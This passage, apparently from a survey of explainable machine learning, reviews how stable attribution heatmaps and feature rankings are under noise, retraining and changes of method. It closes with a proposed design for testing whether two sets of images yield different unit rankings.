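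The reversal is less dramatic in the class results, where the two networks change order only for pneumonia. In the other four classes, the same network leads under both methods, but by different amounts. For example, DenseNet201's lead on COVID-19 grows from 0.105 to 0.414. Tuberculosis has more than half of the weight in the average because it is the rarest class, with at most 141 images. InceptionV3's lead in the average under LayerCAM comes mostly from tuberculosis, since the two networks are nearly tied in an equal average of the other four classes (0.767 and 0.766).

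The ranking of models also depends on the measure of stability. When Elangovan and Ting correlated the heatmaps from the two epochs, the correlation under LayerCAM was 0.403 for ResNet50V2, 0.368 for DenseNet201 and 0.220 for InceptionV3, the reverse of the order by overlap. One possible reason is that InceptionV3's heatmaps exceed 0.2 almost everywhere. Two random regions that each cover 87% of an image would have an overlap of about 0.777.

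Neither method has to be wrong, because the network's weights changed between the two epochs and a changed heatmap may correctly reflect that. Each network was also apparently trained only once, so another training run of InceptionV3 might have given a different score.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found that six attribution methods often disagreed across four datasets and models ranging from logistic regression to convolutional networks. Elangovan and Ting say that any paper making claims about stability should test at least two methods with different mathematical foundations. The two methods they use are closely related, so less similar ones might disagree even more.

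### Adding noise to one image

An attribution method can give different scores to two copies of a photograph that look identical to a person. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) introduced MeTFA (median test for feature attribution), a significance test for this instability.

1. Make $N$ copies of the image (10 by default) and add slight random noise to each.
2. Compute a heatmap for every copy, which gives $N$ scores for each pixel.
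3. Divide the scores into a high group and a low group, and use the dividing line as a threshold $h$.
4. For each pixel, count how many of its $N$ scores are above $h$.

If a pixel's median score over all possible noisy copies is no higher than $h$, each copy has at most an even chance of scoring above it. The probability that $k$ or more copies do so, for any $k$ above $N/2$, is then at most

$$\sum_{i=k}^{N}\binom{N}{i}\,\frac{1}{2^{N}}.$$

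With 10 copies, this probability is 1.1% for nine or more scores and 5.5% for eight or more. So at the usual 5% level, MeTFA labels a pixel "important" if at least nine scores are above the threshold, "unimportant" if at least nine are below it, and "undecided" otherwise. The test does not depend on the shape of the noise in the scores, so it works with only a few copies.

MeTFA can also produce a smoother heatmap by dropping each pixel's most extreme scores and averaging the rest. Gan and colleagues tried this with RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and gives high scores to pixels whose presence keeps the class score high. For the network DenseNet169, smoothing reduced the standard deviation of the scores under noise from about 0.12 to 0.05. Simply averaging ten independent scores would divide the standard deviation by about three, so this gain is no more than we would expect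 from ten times the computation.

MeTFA doesn't test the stability of a ranking, because it compares each pixel with a threshold and not with other pixels. Two "important" pixels could swap places from copy to copy and keep the same label. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, test the order directly. They run an attribution method 50 times on the same input and measure how far apart the scores of each pair of features are. If two features have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and averages that differ by $\Delta$, their separation is

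$$d=\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The separation is 0 for identical distributions and approaches 1 as they move apart. It's 0.55 when the averages are one standard deviation apart and 0.81 when they are two apart. A ranking is *k-stable* if $k$ is the largest number of top features that are all separated by at least a chosen amount.

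In Conti and colleagues' experiments on tabular data, the reliable top section of the ranking was generally longer for SHAP than for LIME. On two of the four datasets, SHAP gave almost identical scores in every run, so its separation was perfect. This shows a limit of the measure, which captures only randomness within the attribution method.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, measure whether the top features are enough to fix the prediction. They divide an image into 196 patches, keep the 49 with the highest scores and blank out the others. They then restore up to $r$ of the blank patches at random and check whether the prediction changes. The *soft stability rate* is

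$$\tau_r=\Pr_{\alpha'\sim\Delta_r(\alpha)}\big[f(x\odot\alpha')\cong f(x\odot\alpha)\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the mask that keeps the 49 patches, $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ is the set of masks that keep those and up to $r$ more, $x\odot\alpha$ is the masked image, and $\cong$ means the predicted class is the same. By the paper's formula, 738 random masks are enough to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

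In one example, a vision transformer correctly classified a loggerhead turtle from the patches LIME chose, but adding three more patches changed its prediction to "coral reef". On 2,000 ImageNet images, patches chosen by LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than those chosen by gradient-based methods, and every method had a higher rate than random selection.

The soft stability rate also doesn't measure whether a ranking is stable, because the procedure never computes a second ranking. The order of the 49 patches doesn't affect the rate, and two methods could choose entirely different patches and both have a rate near 1. The test only adds patches, so it doesn't show what happens when an important one is missing. It compares each prediction with the one for the masked image, so if the 49 patches alone lead to the wrong class, the rate can still be high as long as the network keeps predicting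 that class.

MeTFA's first two steps are the most useful part of this work for comparing two sets of images. Rankings computed from noisy copies of the same photographs show how much two rankings can differ when nothing important has changed.

### Training the network again

Retraining changes the network itself, so it is a harder test than adding noise. In *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020), Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues used retraining to measure how well explanations generalise. They divided the training images into five parts and trained five networks, each with a different part left out, so any two networks shared three quarters of their training images.

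For each image, Fel and colleagues compared the heatmap from the one network that had not trained on it with the heatmaps from the other four. The distance $\delta$ between two heatmaps is 1 minus the absolute value of their rank correlation. They put these distances into two sets, $S^{=}$ for cases in which both networks classified the image correctly and $S^{\neq}$ for cases in which only one did. They ignored cases in which both were wrong.

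MeGe (mean generalizability) uses the first set:

$$\text{MeGe}=\Big(1+\frac{1}{|S^{=}|}\sum_{\delta\in S^{=}}\delta\Big)^{-1}.$$

It is high when networks that are both right also have similar heatmaps. ReCo (relative consistency) measures how well a single cut-off $\gamma$ can separate the two sets:

$$\text{ReCo}=\max_{\gamma}\big[\Pr(\delta\in S^{=}\mid\delta\le\gamma)+\Pr(\delta\in S^{\neq}\mid\delta>\gamma)-1\big].$$

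Fel and colleagues' consistency score is 1 if heatmaps are always closer together when both networks are right than when one is wrong. They reason that the same explanation can't justify two contradictory predictions. But a heatmap shows only where the evidence is, and two networks could use the same smudge on a digit as evidence for different classes. Identical heatmaps would not be a contradiction then.

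In the main experiment, Fel and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 50 ImageNet classes and compared seven attribution methods. RISE had a MeGe of 0.66 and a ReCo of 0.59, while plain gradients had 0.40 and 0.20. The order of the methods is more informative than these values, which must be on a different scale because MeGe cannot be lower than 0.5 with the distance defined above.

Fel and colleagues also damaged the networks by adding noise to their weights or training them on wrong labels. Both measures fell as the damage increased. Fidelity, a standard measure of how well a heatmap reflects what a network does, hardly changed, which makes sense because a heatmap can accurately describe a bad network.

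How consistent explanations remain after retraining depends on both the kind of network and the attribution method. On CIFAR-10, Fel and colleagues compared ResNet-18 with *1-Lipschitz* networks of similar accuracy, whose output can't change by more than the input does. For plain gradients, the consistency score ReCo was higher in the 1-Lipschitz networks (0.81, versus 0.15 in ResNet-18), but for Grad-CAM++ it was lower (0.24 versus 0.49).

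Networks trained on the same images can also differ. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) kept the training images the same and changed the initial weights, the order of the images or the randomness in dropout. They trained 100 networks for each kind of change and another 100 with all three together. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-20 networks in each group had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point or less. Even so, for up to half of the test images, at least two networks in a group disagreed about the label.

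Apicella and colleagues then used four attribution methods to compare heatmaps from pairs of networks that gave an image the same label. For image classifiers, the overlap between the top-scoring pixels depended only weakly on which source of randomness they had changed. The overlap also stayed almost the same whether they included only the most accurate networks or all those within 3 points of the best, so picking the most accurate networks doesn't solve the problem. For networks trained on tabular data, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap most.

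Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, compared retraining with a change of architecture. They froze six pretrained image networks and trained a small add-on for each to predict how authentic people would find an AI-generated picture. They trained each add-on ten times, with different initial weights and data splits, and compared the top 5% of pixels in the resulting Grad-CAM heatmaps. The average overlap between the ten versions was 0.77 for ResNet152 but 0.41 for DenseNet161, although the two networks' predictions were similarly consistent across versions.

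Agreement between architectures was generally weak. When Re Depaolini and Hasson scored pixels by masking small squares of the image, the correlations between architectures were close to zero, except between two closely related VGG networks (0.35). Agreement within an architecture would probably have been lower with full retraining, because all ten versions shared the same frozen part of the network. Full retraining can make a large difference in vision transformers. In one experiment in *The Explainability Illusion* (2026), three networks trained on the same kind of data from different random seeds fell into three different categories of explainability.

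### Why a global ranking can be stable when single explanations are not

Most of these tests compare explanations for one image at a time. A global ranking averages over many images, which removes much of the noise, as in the earlier 100-image example, so it can stay the same even when the rankings for single images vary a lot.

Retraining can shift a feature's scores on every image, and averaging over images doesn't remove that shift. Suppose features A and B have average scores of 0.5 and 0.4, and retraining shifts each average with a standard deviation of 0.1. If these shifts are independent and normally distributed, B would rank above A in about 24% of the retrained networks, even with an unlimited number of images. Reducing this variation requires averaging over networks as well.

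The published evidence is consistent with this, although the clearest results come from outside image classification. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (Padi, Morampudi and colleagues, 2026) used boosted decision trees with 13 features to predict whether students would answer questions correctly. The global SHAP rankings had rank correlations of 0.989 to 1.000 across changes to the random seed, the data split or the way SHAP handles missing features. With 13 features, a correlation of 0.989 is equivalent to two pairs of neighbouring features swapping places.

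Stable rankings can still be wrong. Padi and colleagues found duplicate records in one of their datasets that leaked the correct answers into the features, and removing the duplicates changed the ranking. Retraining cannot reveal such an error because every new model learns from the same faulty data. Averaging also doesn't remove credit that a method consistently gives to the wrong features, such as the credit Shapley values give to unused inputs, which *Regional Explanations* criticises.

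Grouping related features also makes rankings more stable. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) trained each of several kinds of delivery-route planning network four times. The stop with the highest score was the same in only about half of the comparisons between retrained networks, while the most important family of features was the same in 63% to 99%, depending on the kind of network. Some of this difference arises simply because there are fewer families than stops to choose from.

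For image classifiers, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) used heatmaps to look for shortcuts and found that most of its dataset-level correlations were stable when the networks were retrained. It didn't measure how much the individual heatmaps changed after retraining. A direct test of the asymmetry would compare both kinds of explanation in the same set of retrained classifiers.

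### A comparison that isolates the effect of the images

Before attributing a difference in rankings to the images, a researcher has to compare it with the differences caused by sampling, the method and training. For the albatross photographs, the researcher could do this as follows.

1. Choose the performance measure, the layer, the length of the top list and the measure of overlap before looking at any results. Use only photographs that every network in the study classifies correctly, as Elangovan and Ting did, so that errors don't cause the difference.
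2. Draw several separate sets of 50 photographs of birds in flight, and the same number of sets of close-ups. The sets should be equal in size because larger sets give steadier rankings.
3. Rank the units on every set, and calculate the average overlap between two sets of flight photographs ($J_{FF}$), between two sets of close-ups ($J_{CC}$) and between one set of each kind ($J_{FC}$). The effect of the images is the gap

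$$G=\tfrac12\,(J_{FF}+J_{CC})-J_{FC}.$$

4. Calculate $G$ for many random splits of the combined photographs to see how large a gap chance can produce.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with at least one very different attribution method, such as ablation if the first was based on gradients.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with several networks trained from different initial weights.

Suppose the overlap is 0.70 within the flight photographs, 0.66 within the close-ups and 0.41 between the two kinds. The average overlap within a kind is then 0.68, a gap of 0.27 over the overlap between kinds. If the random groups almost never produce a gap above 0.05, sampling noise can't explain the result.

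The researcher should compare networks by their gaps rather than their lists of units. Unit 322 in one network doesn't correspond to unit 322 in a network trained from different initial weights, so the two lists could have almost no overlap even if the networks work in the same way. The gap avoids this problem because each overlap used to calculate it is measured within a single network.

| Where the gap is larger than chance | Most likely explanation |
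|---|---|
| Every method and every network | The two kinds of photograph |
| One method, in every network | Something that only this method measures |
| Every method, in one network | The way this network happened to train |
| Nowhere | Sampling noise, or too few photographs to detect a difference |

*AtomEx* (2026) used a similar baseline for explanations of a vision transformer. Its method trains a simpler model to imitate the transformer and uses groups of pixels to explain decisions. The researchers trained the simpler model from three random seeds and matched the groups between seeds. As the baseline, they paired explanations of different photographs at random. In each comparison, all but one or two groups had a match with an overlap of 0.33 to 0.85, compared with about 0.05 for the random pairs.

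For methods that score each photograph separately, most of the compute in this design goes to training the extra networks, because every draw and random split can reuse stored scores, as in *Certified Circuits*.

The number of networks to train depends on the claim. If a hospital wants to know whether its own classifier treats two groups of patients differently, a gap in that classifier is enough evidence, and other networks are relevant only if the hospital plans to retrain it. A claim about how networks of this kind recognise albatrosses requires testing several networks. If the true gap were zero and each network were equally likely to show a positive or a negative gap, three networks would all show a positive gap 12.5% of the time, and five would do so about 3% of the time.
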